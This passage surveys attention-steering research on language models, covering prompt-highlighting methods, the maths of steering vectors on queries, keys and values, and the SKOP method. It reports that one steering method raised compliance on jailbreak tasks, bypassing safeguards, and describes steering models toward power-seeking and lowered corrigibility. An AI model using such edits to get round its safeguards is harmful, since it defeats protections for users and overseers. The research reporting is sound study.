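The two studies also strengthened attention to different things. Gupta and colleagues boosted attention to the only source of a particular fact, at the step where the model needed it. Dangal and Shakya boosted attention to words that seldom contain the answer, at every step. Their null result is compatible with the gains from timed boosting and resembles the failure of constant boosting. It is evidence against the idea that a model always uses its context better when it attends more to grammatically important words.

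Dangal and Shakya draw a broader conclusion, that average attention describes a model's processing but does not largely determine it. Part of their support is a test in which a model has to prefer a target name to three distractors. They argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict success. Across their models, though, the order is what attention would predict:

| Model | Fall in attention between 5 and 80 tokens | Target preferred at 80 tokens |
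|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |

Comparing three models of different quality provides little evidence for or against the conclusion. The results within each model support it better. Llama 3.2 1B and OPT-1.3B both did better as the target moved further away, even though attention falls with distance. But moving the target also changed the spacing between the facts.

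Inserting commas had a different effect from boosting attention to existing ones. In GPT-2, at 80 tokens, inserting commas at clause boundaries lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007, while inserting random words lowered it by 0.029. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the commas improved the rank of the right word. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma gives the model an extra position for computation, whereas a bias only changes how much the model takes from existing positions.

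*Summarize Before You Speak with ARACH* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) also adds positions, each of which collects a summary of the preceding text. This raised the smallest GPT-2 model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 46.9 to as much as 50.4 per cent, without further training. The gains on story-ending and question-answering tasks were below one point.

### Letting users mark what matters

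Another line of work lets a user mark part of a prompt for emphasis and strengthens attention to that part. It began with PASTA, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01 and renormalises, which is equivalent to multiplying the marked tokens' weights by 100 before renormalising. Adding a large constant to the marked tokens' weights after the softmax would instead make those weights nearly equal, erasing the head's preferences among the marked tokens.

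The researchers selected the heads by steering each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keeping those that helped on every task. On four tasks with the 2023 model LLaMA-7B, PASTA scored an average of 95.5, compared with 67.3 for a plain prompt and 73.5 for a prompt with three worked examples. When the heads were selected without using the evaluated task, the average was 85.9.

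Too much emphasis can also make PASTA's results worse. On a task that asked for JSON output, steering every attention head gave worse results than no steering. With the older model GPT-J, PASTA produced valid JSON in 91.5 per cent of cases on this task but the right content in only 18.6 per cent.

Later methods mainly try to avoid this drawback. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) presents SpotLight, which sets a target for the attention mass on the marked text. If a head's mass is below the target, SpotLight adds the logarithm of the ratio of the target to the current mass to the marked tokens' logits. Otherwise it does nothing. InstABoost, by Guardieiro and colleagues, adds the same bias in every head. The table applies the formulas to three heads that initially give the marked text different amounts of attention.

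| Method | Start 0.001 | Start 0.05 | Start 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, if it selects the head | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| InstABoost, multiplier 20 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

SpotLight leaves heads alone if they already attend to the marked text, but it makes large changes to heads that normally attend elsewhere. InstABoost does the reverse. Guardieiro and colleagues argue that SpotLight's large changes can draw attention away from the user's question. In one example, the instruction was to express sadness, and the user asked for a definition of art. With SpotLight's attention target set to 0.4, the model expressed sadness but did not define art.

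They compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The scores are the proportion of successful answers.

| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Emotion | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Jailbreak | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Question answering | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Toxicity | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

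Stronger attention to an instruction helped most with tone and persona, but did not improve factual answers or reduce toxicity. The jailbreak tasks count compliance with a harmful request as success, so the same edit that enforces an operator's rules can also bypass a model's safeguards.

Rankings of these methods depend heavily on their settings. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as a minimum word count, SpotLight raised the share of prompts that Llama 3.1 8B followed completely from 42 to 51 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for PASTA. Over five-turn conversations, it cut the average decline in accuracy from 18.2 to 9.3 per cent. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, found the opposite ranking on IFEval, with scores of 73.5 for their unsteered model,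 66.7 for PASTA and 59.7 for SpotLight, but a second configuration of each method scored above 76.

Kang and Kim's own method, DIRECTER, scored 78.8. It multiplies the keys of the instruction tokens by a constant, which scales their attention logits by the same amount. This raises positive logits and lowers negative ones, so it amplifies a head's existing attention pattern instead of increasing attention to every instruction token. At each step, DIRECTER checks how probable the steered model's top token is under the unsteered model. If that probability is too low relative to that of the unsteered model's most likely token, DIRECTER halves the number of steered layers and repeats the check, and if necessary it turns steering off for that step.

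This check protects the content of an answer. On arithmetic problems with a required output format, SpotLight got the format right in 98.8 per cent of cases but the arithmetic right in only 38.0 per cent. DIRECTER got the format right in 99.1 per cent and the arithmetic right in 86.9 per cent. A prompt with worked examples did about as well, at 98.9 and 87.1 per cent, without any edit to the model.

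*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEKA, which also edits keys. SEKA compares a passage's keys when the question is relevant with its keys when the question is irrelevant, to find the directions linked to relevance. It then strengthens the marked tokens' keys along those directions, in the heads where the two sets of keys differ most. Because the edit comes before the attention calculation, SEKA can use fast kernels such as FlashAttention. On prompts of about 4,400 tokens, Qwen3-8B took 0.55 seconds without steering, 0.58 with SEKA and 1.58 with PASTA.

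In one test, the prompt gives an old fact and a newer one that replaces it, and the score is how often the model assigns the newer one a higher probability. In another, the model must replace "he" and "she" with "they" throughout a biography. The last column shows SEKA with random directions instead of the learned ones.

| Test and model | No steering | Asterisks around the text | PASTA | SEKA | Random directions |
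|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| New fact, Gemma 3 12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |
| Pronouns, Qwen3-8B | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| Pronouns, Gemma 3 12B | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 97.7 | 47.3 |

Steering makes a large difference when two statements in the prompt compete. It adds little to a task that a current model already does well, and PASTA made Gemma much worse at it. Random directions gave Qwen3-8B nearly the full gain on the new facts, so that model's benefit hardly depends on finding directions that represent relevance, but the learned directions were essential for Gemma.

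Li and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually do worst when that passage is in the middle. Steering attention towards the middle passages made the models do well in these cases. Steering it towards all 30 passages mostly helped when the answer was at the beginning or end, and sometimes made results worse when it was in the middle.

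## How a steering vector can change attention

PASTA, SpotLight and SEKA change attention to text that a user has marked, whereas activation steering uses no marked text and adds the same vector at every position it steers. Any shift in attention depends on how this vector combines with the existing queries and keys. Adding it to the query can move nearly all of a head's attention to a few tokens. The head's attention weights don't change if the vector is added to all keys or all values, at least in a simplified head without normalisation or position encoding. Real models have both, and they change some of the results.

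### Adding a vector to the query

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $r$ to the query $q$ of the token that the model is processing. The logit of token $j$ becomes

$$s'_j = \frac{(q+r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = s_j + \frac{r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Each token's logit changes by the dot product of $r$ and that token's key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that the softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits. A change that is equal for all tokens therefore has no effect on the weights.

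In the earlier example, the keys of "humans", "cannot" and "eat" are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and the divisor is 2.

| Vector added to the query | Logits | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| (2, 0, 2, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| (2, −2, 2, 0) | 2, 2, 1 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 |
| (20, −20, 20, 0) | 2, 11, 10 | 0.000, 0.731, 0.269 |

The vector (2, 0, 2, 0) has a dot product of 2 with every key, so it adds 1 to all three logits and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The vector (2, −2, 2, 0) has a dot product of 0 with the key of "humans" and 2 with the other two keys. The logit of "humans" stays at 2, but its attention weight falls from 0.665 to 0.422 because the other two logits rise by 1. At ten times the strength, "humans" receives almost no attention.

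Torop and colleagues write the effect as a change in the ratio between two tokens' weights:

$$\frac{\alpha'_i}{\alpha'_j} = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r\cdot(k_i-k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

For a given vector, the change in the ratio of two tokens' weights depends only on the difference between their keys. The keys of "humans" and "cannot" differ by (0, 1, 0, 0), and the dot product of this difference with (2, −2, 2, 0) is −2. The exponent is therefore −1, and the ratio of their weights falls from 2.72 to 1. The keys of "cannot" and "eat" have equal dot products with the vector, so the ratio of their weights stays at 2.72 in every row of the table.

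Luo and colleagues prove that adding a vector to a query leaves attention unchanged only if the vector is at right angles to the difference between every pair of keys. In a real head with thousands of tokens, few vectors meet this condition exactly. The effect can still be small, because the keys in the models they studied vary mostly along a few directions.

### Adding a vector to the keys or values

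If the researcher instead adds a vector $u$ to every key, the product for token $j$ becomes $q\cdot k_j + q\cdot u$. The extra $q\cdot u$ is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the softmax. Some models learn such a vector during training, called the key bias. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) showed that removing this bias does not change attention, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calls this result well known.

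The gpt-oss models are an exception, because their softmax has an extra learned term in the denominator. In the earlier example with a term of 1, about 8 per cent of the attention went to no token. Adding 1 to all three logits reduces this to 3 per cent, because the learned term does not grow with the others. Each token then receives more attention, though the ratios between tokens stay the same.

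Values play no part in the logits, so adding a vector $w$ to every value cannot change the head's weights. The output becomes

$$\sum_j \alpha_j (v_j + w) = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j + w\sum_j \alpha_j = o + w,$$

because the weights sum to 1. In the example, adding (3, −1) to all three values moves the output from (7.55, 3.35) to (10.55, 2.35), whatever the weights are. The result enters the residual stream, so heads in later layers can still attend differently.

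No change to the query could have produced that output, because the first entries of the three values are 10, 0 and 10, and a weighted average of them cannot exceed 10. Query steering can only change the weights on the values already in the context, while value steering can add something that none of those values contain.

This may explain a pattern in Torop and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first two columns give the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and the last two give the percentage of free-form answers that were both true and informative.

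| Model | Choice, query steering | Choice, value steering | Free, query steering | Free, value steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 79.0 | 65.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.8 | 86.0 | 75.7 | 82.7 |

Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering suits multiple-choice questions because the prompt contains the correct answer, so the model only needs to attend to it. The larger gap on free answers fits this idea, but the advantage on multiple choice is weak evidence. For Gemma, it amounts to about two of the 243 test questions.

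Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) described in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* a steering vector that worked mainly without changing the attention weights. They trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, then added the one from the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to individual parts of the final layer. Adding it to any one head's queries or keys had little effect on accuracy, but adding it to the values of one particular head worked as well as steering the whole layer. A new vector, trained to be added just after the attention step, worked equally well, as expected if steering the values changes the head's output from $o$ to $o + w$. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, no single head accounted for the gain.

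### Adding one vector to all the attention inputs

Every head in a layer computes its queries, keys and values from the same input, the normalised residual stream. A vector added to this input at every position therefore changes all three. Multiplied by the head's three matrices, it becomes a vector $r$ in the query, $u$ in every key and $w$ in every value. The product of the new query and a new key has four terms:

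$$(q+r)\cdot(k_j+u) = q\cdot k_j + r\cdot k_j + q\cdot u + r\cdot u .$$

The table works this out for $r$ = (2, −2, 2, 0) and $u$ = (1, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | $q\cdot k_j$ | $r\cdot k_j$ | $q\cdot u$ | $r\cdot u$ | Sum | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| humans | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| cannot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| eat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The products $q\cdot u$ and $r\cdot u$ are the same in every row, so they cancel in the softmax, and only $r\cdot k_j$ can change the attention weights. The weights are therefore 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, the same as when $r$ was added to the query alone.

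Torop and colleagues conclude that steering the attention inputs is the same as steering the queries and values with equal strength, which they argue is a poor compromise. For three behaviours, they found the highest strengths that kept incoherent or ungrammatical answers to at most 3 per cent. For truthfulness, they compared the best-performing strengths. In every case, the strength for queries was 3 to 8 times that for values. Someone who steers the attention inputs must therefore stop at the limit for values, which is well below the limit for queries.

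Separate strengths often helped. One test scored answers from 1 to 4 for corrigibility, defined here as willingness to take on goals that are less helpful, honest or harmless. When steered towards this behaviour, Gemma scored 3.61 with separate strengths and 3.03 with steered attention inputs. Steering the inputs did better on free-form answers to TruthfulQA, at 90.5 per cent against 86.4 per cent. That result doesn't necessarily count against separate strengths, which include equal strengths as a special case, because Torop and colleagues tried only ten pairs of strengths on this task, all in the same ratio.

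### Why the terms do not cancel in the residual stream

Most steering methods add their vector to the residual stream before normalisation. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) analyses how this step changes a steering vector. The divisor depends on the token's own vector as well as the steering vector, so each key receives a differently scaled copy of $u$.

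Suppose two tokens have residual vectors with RMS values of 1 and 10, and the steering vector has an RMS of 1 and is at right angles to both. After steering, normalisation divides the first token's vector by $\sqrt{2}$ (1.41) and the second's by $\sqrt{101}$ (10.05). The first token's key therefore receives 0.71 of $u$ and the second's only 0.10. If $q\cdot u$ would add 1 to a logit at full size, it adds 0.71 to the first token's logit and 0.10 to the second's. This difference alone raises the first token's weight relative to the second's by 84 per cent. Normalisation also shrinks the first token's original key by 29 per cent and the second's by less than 1 per cent, which changes the logits further.

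Very strong steering makes the tokens' own content negligible. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as steering at every position grows stronger, the model's output approaches a fixed distribution that does not depend on the prompt. By the same reasoning, all keys in the next layer approach the same vector, so, position encoding aside, the attention weights approach an even spread over the context. Strong query steering instead concentrates attention on the tokens whose keys best match the query.

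Normalisation also affects the values. Cheng and colleagues show that the steering vector still adds a fixed direction to a head's output, but the amount depends on which tokens the head attends to. If the head in the example gives 90 per cent of its attention to the token with an RMS of 1 and the rest to the other, its output receives 0.65 of $w$. If the attention weights are reversed, it receives 0.16. The added direction can have a recognisable meaning; in Gemma 2 2B, one head in layer 16 turned vectors for steering refusal into directions close to words such as "forbidding".

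Rotary position encoding breaks the cancellation even when the software adds the vector after normalisation. It treats the entries of queries and keys as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens (*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, 2026). If every key receives the same $u$ before the rotation, the query's product with $u$ differs between positions and so does not cancel.

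With the standard frequencies, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. If that pair is (2, 0) in the query and (1, 0) in $u$, their product is 2 at the current token, 1.08 one token back, −0.83 two tokens back and −1.98 three tokens back. The slowest pair in a head with 128 entries turns by only about 0.0001 radians per token. With the same values, its product is still 1.99 a thousand tokens back, so it adds almost the same amount to each of those tokens' scores and barely changes attention. Steering can therefore favour tokens at certain distances through the fast pairs, whatever those tokens are.

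Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their proofs and write that their arguments extend to it with minor modifications. A vector added to the keys after rotation does still cancel, but their result on attention inputs does not extend exactly, because there the vector is added before rotation. In the models they tested, steering attention inputs is therefore only approximately equivalent to steering queries and values.

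Even if every token receives the same vector, the resulting changes can differ between tokens in later layers, because each layer processes the change differently for different tokens. Sinii and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the change at each token and the average change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after steering. It then declined, but stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the final layers.

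### Steering only the answer

Contrastive activation addition, the method of Rimsky and colleagues, steers only after the user's prompt, so the keys of the generated tokens change and those of the prompt do not. In the simplified head, every token's logit still changes by $r\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, and each generated token's logit also changes by

$$c = \frac{q\cdot u + r\cdot u}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

This shift no longer cancels, because the prompt tokens do not receive it. If the generated tokens held a share $g$ of the attention, and $r\cdot k_j$ is the same for all tokens, their new share is

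$$g' = \frac{g\,e^{c}}{1-g+g\,e^{c}} .$$

An attention share of 0.30 rises to 0.41 with a shift of +0.5 and falls to 0.21 with a shift of −0.5. The ratios of attention between tokens within the prompt stay the same, as do those within the answer. The model can therefore attend less to its instructions even though steering has not changed their keys.

Reversing the steering vector changes the sign of both $r$ and $u$, so $q\cdot u$ changes sign but $r\cdot u$ does not. The shift is therefore not simply reversed. Doubling the strength doubles $q\cdot u$ and quadruples $r\cdot u$. The table is based on the assumptions that at a strength of 1, $q\cdot u$ adds 0.3 to the logit and $r\cdot u$ adds 0.2, and that the query before steering stays the same.

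| Strength | From $q\cdot u$ | From $r\cdot u$ | Shift $c$ | Share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| −1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.63 |

Here, strong steering towards a behaviour and strong steering away from it both move attention from the prompt to the answer, so reversing the direction of steering does not necessarily reverse the change in attention.

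In practice, $r\cdot k_j$ differs between tokens and can also move attention between the prompt and the answer. Luo and colleagues derive that, for any two groups of tokens, the first gains attention mass if every logit in it rises by more than every logit in the second. When the changes overlap, the result depends on how much attention each token had before steering.

The position where steering starts also matters. The query used to predict the first generated token is at the last prompt position, which is usually part of the assistant marker. Steering can therefore affect the choice of that token if it starts at the marker, but not if it starts at the token itself.

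Some software steers only the last position in each forward pass. With a KV cache, this has nearly the same effect as steering the whole answer, because each answer token was once in the last position and its steered key stays in the cache. Without a cache, the software recomputes the earlier tokens without steering, so only the current token's key is steered.

In a real model, normalisation and rotary encoding make the shift vary among the generated tokens too. The shift also varies between heads and can raise attention to the answer in one head while lowering it in another, so averaging over heads can hide most of the change.

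## Attention measured before and after steering

A steered model soon writes different words from an unsteered one, and from then on the two runs attend to different text. Suppose a steering vector makes answers longer and attention to the prompt falls. The vector may have changed how queries match keys, but a longer answer would also reduce attention to the prompt in an unsteered model. Comparing one steered answer with one unsteered answer cannot separate these causes.

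### Separating the vector from the text

A crossed comparison can separate the steering vector's direct effect on attention from the effect of the different text it produces. The researcher generates one answer with steering and one without, then runs each finished answer through the model under teacher forcing, once with the vector and once without it. The table gives the attention mass on the prompt in an invented example.

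| | Text written without steering | Text written with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Processed without steering | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Processed with steering | 0.55 | 0.42 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would show only the fall from 0.60 to 0.42. Adding the vector to the unsteered text lowers the mass by 0.05, and changing the text without adding the vector lowers it by 0.12. The remaining 0.01 arises because the vector has a slightly larger effect on the steered text, where it lowers the mass from 0.48 to 0.42. The change in text therefore accounts for 67 per cent of the total fall of 0.18 if the researcher changes the text first, and 72 per cent if the researcher adds the vector first.

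The effect of the vector is easier to measure than the effect of the text. When both runs use the same text, the weights can be compared token by token. Two different texts have different words at the same position, and even two unsteered answers to the same prompt can differ if the software samples tokens at random. If a second unsteered answer had a mass of 0.50, the 0.12 in the example would mean little. Measuring the text's effect requires comparing many answers at equal lengths.

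The teacher-forced runs must also add the vector at the same positions as during generation. If the original run steered only the answer, steering the prompt too in the repeat would change the prompt's keys and values, which the original run did not change.

### Attention lost from focus tokens

Luo and colleagues measured how query-space steering shifts attention in Llama 3.1 8B. For each head and decoding step, they take the fewest tokens that together hold at least 80 per cent of the attention in the unsteered model. They call these focus tokens, and all others tail tokens. In contexts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens held 80 per cent of the mass. If $F$ is the set of focus tokens, the change caused by steering is

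$$\Delta M = \sum_{j \in F} \alpha_j^{\text{steered}} - \sum_{j \in F} \alpha_j^{\text{unsteered}} .$$

A vector for power-seeking was added to the queries of every head. The table gives the percentage of all combinations of head and decoding step in which the focus mass then fell by at least a given amount. SKOP, the paper's modified form of steering, limits these losses.

| Fall in focus mass | Ordinary prompts, query steering | Ordinary prompts, SKOP | Power-seeking prompts, query steering | Power-seeking prompts, SKOP |
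|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.10 | 31% | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| At least 0.15 | 22% | 4% | 20% | 7% |
| At least 0.25 | 10% | 1% | 8% | 3% |

The formula compares weights at the same position, so both runs need the same text. Teacher forcing would ensure this, but the published description doesn't mention it. If the steered model wrote its own text, part of the loss would come from the difference in text, as in the invented example.

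Almost any disturbance would also cause some loss, because the focus tokens are defined as those with the most attention before steering. Suppose a head gives four tokens attention weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first two are the focus tokens, with a mass of 0.8. Shuffling the four weights can lower that mass but never raise it. Repeating the measurement with a random vector of the same length as the steering vector would show how much of the loss comes from disturbance alone.

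The definition also assumes that the tokens with the most attention are the ones the model needs, even when they are attention sinks. The first token, which receives most of the attention in Llama 3.1 8B, probably accounts for most of the focus mass in many heads. A fall in focus mass could therefore mean that a head attends less to a number in the question, or only that it attends less to the sink. Either change could harm the answer, but for different reasons.

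### How SKOP limits the shift

SKOP stands for Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections. Because a query vector reroutes attention only through the differences between keys, Luo and colleagues ran the unsteered model on 4,000 example prompts and collected the differences between the keys of focus tokens and tail tokens. For each head, they found the few directions that account for 90 per cent of the squared length of these differences. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, SKOP replaces the steering vector $r$ with

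$$\tilde r = r - U U^{\top} r ,$$

which removes the part of $r$ that lies along them.

For example, in the head that processes "humans cannot eat", the focus tokens are "humans" and "cannot", which together hold 0.910 of the attention, and "eat" is the only tail token. The key differences are (1, 1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0). SKOP removes only one direction, approximately (0.66, 0.37, −0.66, 0), because it accounts for 91 per cent of the differences' total squared length.

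| Vector added to the query | "humans" | "cannot" | "eat" | Focus mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| Original, (2, −2, 2, 0) | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.845 |
| Main direction removed, (2.49, −1.73, 1.51, 0) | 0.483 | 0.421 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| All directions removed, (2, 0, 2, 0) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.910 |

With the main direction removed, "cannot" still gains nearly as much attention as under the original vector, but almost all of it comes from "humans", the other focus token. Removing every direction leaves the weights unchanged. This also prevents steering, because a query vector can act only through the attention weights. Luo and colleagues observed this when they removed the directions along which keys vary most, regardless of whether that variation was between focus and tail tokens. Removing directions that accounted for only 20 per cent of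 the variance largely ended the steering effect.

Most heads need no correction, so SKOP changes the vector only in the 20 per cent of heads where the original vector most disturbs the gap between focus and tail tokens. In the results below, a language model scored the first three behaviours from 1 to 4, and the other rows are percentages. The last four rows show average performance across the four steering tasks on abilities that the steering was not meant to change.

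| Test | Unsteered | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| ARC, science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
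| GSM8K, school mathematics | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and most of the model's abilities. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 53 points with ordinary query steering and by 9 with SKOP. The GSM8K figures come from a sample of 100 questions, so the smaller fall is much less certain than the larger one. Results on Gemma 9B were similar, with GSM8K scores of 79.0 unsteered, 20.4 with query steering and 66.4 with SKOP.

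The damage from ordinary query steering is partly due to its strength, which Luo and colleagues set to maximise the target behaviour. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes query steering as more local than adding a vector to the residual stream, because it only reweights values already in the context. It can still do harm by putting weight on the wrong tokens, whose values are of little use. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, residual-stream steering did more damage than query steering on three of the four ability tests, but both methods reduced the unsteered score by about half or more on most tests.

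### Errors that fit the loss of attention

In some of its mistakes, the steered model seems to overlook information in the question. In one GSM8K problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. Under power-seeking steering, the model replied that "the cost of the pizza is not provided". With SKOP, it gave the correct total of $18 and added a remark about building strategic influence.

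At one fixed steering strength, Luo and colleagues found that query steering lowered accuracy on the 100 questions from 75 to 53 per cent, and in 11 per cent of answers the model wrongly said that information was missing. With SKOP, accuracy was 70 per cent and the error appeared in 1 per cent of answers. These false claims can therefore explain at most half of the 22-point drop under query steering. To confirm that the model had stopped attending to the price, a researcher would have to measure the attention weight on "$15".

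Another experiment split the steering vector into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and applied each part separately, only to the heads that SKOP corrects. The ability score is the average of the HellaSwag and GSM8K scores.

| Vector | TruthfulQA | Ability | Focus mass fell by at least 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
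| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

Across the four steered conditions, the more often the focus mass fell, the lower the model's ability was. The last row shows that vector length alone does not explain this, because two vectors of equal length reduced ability by very different amounts. It also shows that the removed part can steer the model when it is strong enough, so useful and harmful directions are not cleanly separated.

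Query steering acts only through attention weights, so the lost ability must come from some change in attention. The experiment shows less clearly which change is responsible, because attention also moves among the focus tokens and among the tail tokens. Luo and colleagues only suggest that movement among the focus tokens produces most of the steering effect that SKOP retains. Vectors added to the residual stream also alter values and MLP outputs, so their effects can't be attributed to attention in the same way. Researchers have to freeze the attention weights to see whether they matter, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal.

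### Steering in long prompts

Rerouting attention should reduce accuracy most when the answer depends on a few tokens in a long text. Luo and colleagues tested this with RULER tasks that hide a fact among irrelevant sentences. The steering vector represented an instruction to put the whole response in quotation marks. The table gives the percentage of correct retrievals and the percentage of responses in quotation marks.

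| Measure | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, unsteered | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Retrieval, query steering | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Retrieval, SKOP | 99.8 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |
| Quotation marks, query steering | 88.5 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| Quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |

As the prompt grew, ordinary query steering lost its effect and the model lost its ability to retrieve facts. Steering was therefore not simply trading retrieval for quotation marks, since the quotation marks should then have persisted while retrieval declined. Both may have declined because a longer prompt contains more tail tokens whose keys happen to match the steering vector.

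This explanation is still an inference. The focus sets Luo and colleagues report come from contexts of about 100 to 360 tokens, far shorter than the prompts where retrieval failed. The test also covers only one model and one formatting instruction.

### Steering attention towards a source

Steering can also move attention towards useful content. In *Steering Where to Listen*, Lin and Lee (2026) studied models that take both sound and text. They built a steering vector by giving the model the same recording with two instructions, "Focus on the meaningful part of the audio" and "Focus on the entire audio", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Earlier methods had compared activations with and without sound.

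They measured the share of attention on the audio tokens in Qwen2-Audio under four conditions: no intervention, an added instruction to focus, the earlier kind of vector, and their own vector. Only their vector clearly raised the share, mostly in later layers. They measured each condition in a forward pass over a given input, so differences in the model's answers cannot explain the result.

The comparison still favours the new vector in two small ways. An instruction adds text tokens, which take some attention from the audio. Lin and Lee also multiplied both vectors by 0.1 without scaling them to the same length, so one may have been a stronger intervention.

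To test whether steering increases attention to the relevant part of the audio, and not just to the audio as a whole, Lin and Lee joined three five-second clips, such as a dog, a cat and someone speaking French, and made a steering vector from a question about one of them. They ran the model with and without this vector and found the five-second window whose share of the attention grew most with it. The table shows what percentage of the correct clip this window covered. For comparison, they also asked the model directly when the sound began.

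| Method | First clip | Middle clip | Last clip | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random window | 20.8 | 41.6 | 20.8 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio, asked directly | 36.9 | 53.0 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio, attention shift | 36.9 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 60.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, asked directly | 98.9 | 33.5 | 7.9 | 46.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, attention shift | 74.0 | 48.3 | 83.9 | 68.7 |

The shift in attention located the sounds much better than the models' answers did. When asked directly, Audio Flamingo 3 placed nearly every sound at the beginning. The first clip was the hardest for Qwen2-Audio, although Lin and Lee write that the middle clip was the hardest for both models. Audio Flamingo 3's result for the middle clip was barely better than chance, which is higher there because a random window covers more of the middle than of the ends.

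The vector for each sound came from the same recording that the model then processed. When asked which part of the audio has the sound of a cat, the model may already have located the sound, so the vector could contain that location. Testing the vector on a recording with the clips in another order would show whether it directs attention to the sound of a cat or to a particular time.

*To Copy or Not to Copy*, by Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), examines steering text models between relying on the context and relying on their own knowledge. For example, a prompt might say that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas when the model has learned that it is in Antarctica. Adding a vector at the tokens of the false answer raised Gemma 2 2B's share of true answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from near zero to as much as 66 per cent. In up to 34 per cent of cases, the opposite vector,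 at a tenth of the strength, made the model copy an answer that the context mentioned only in passing.

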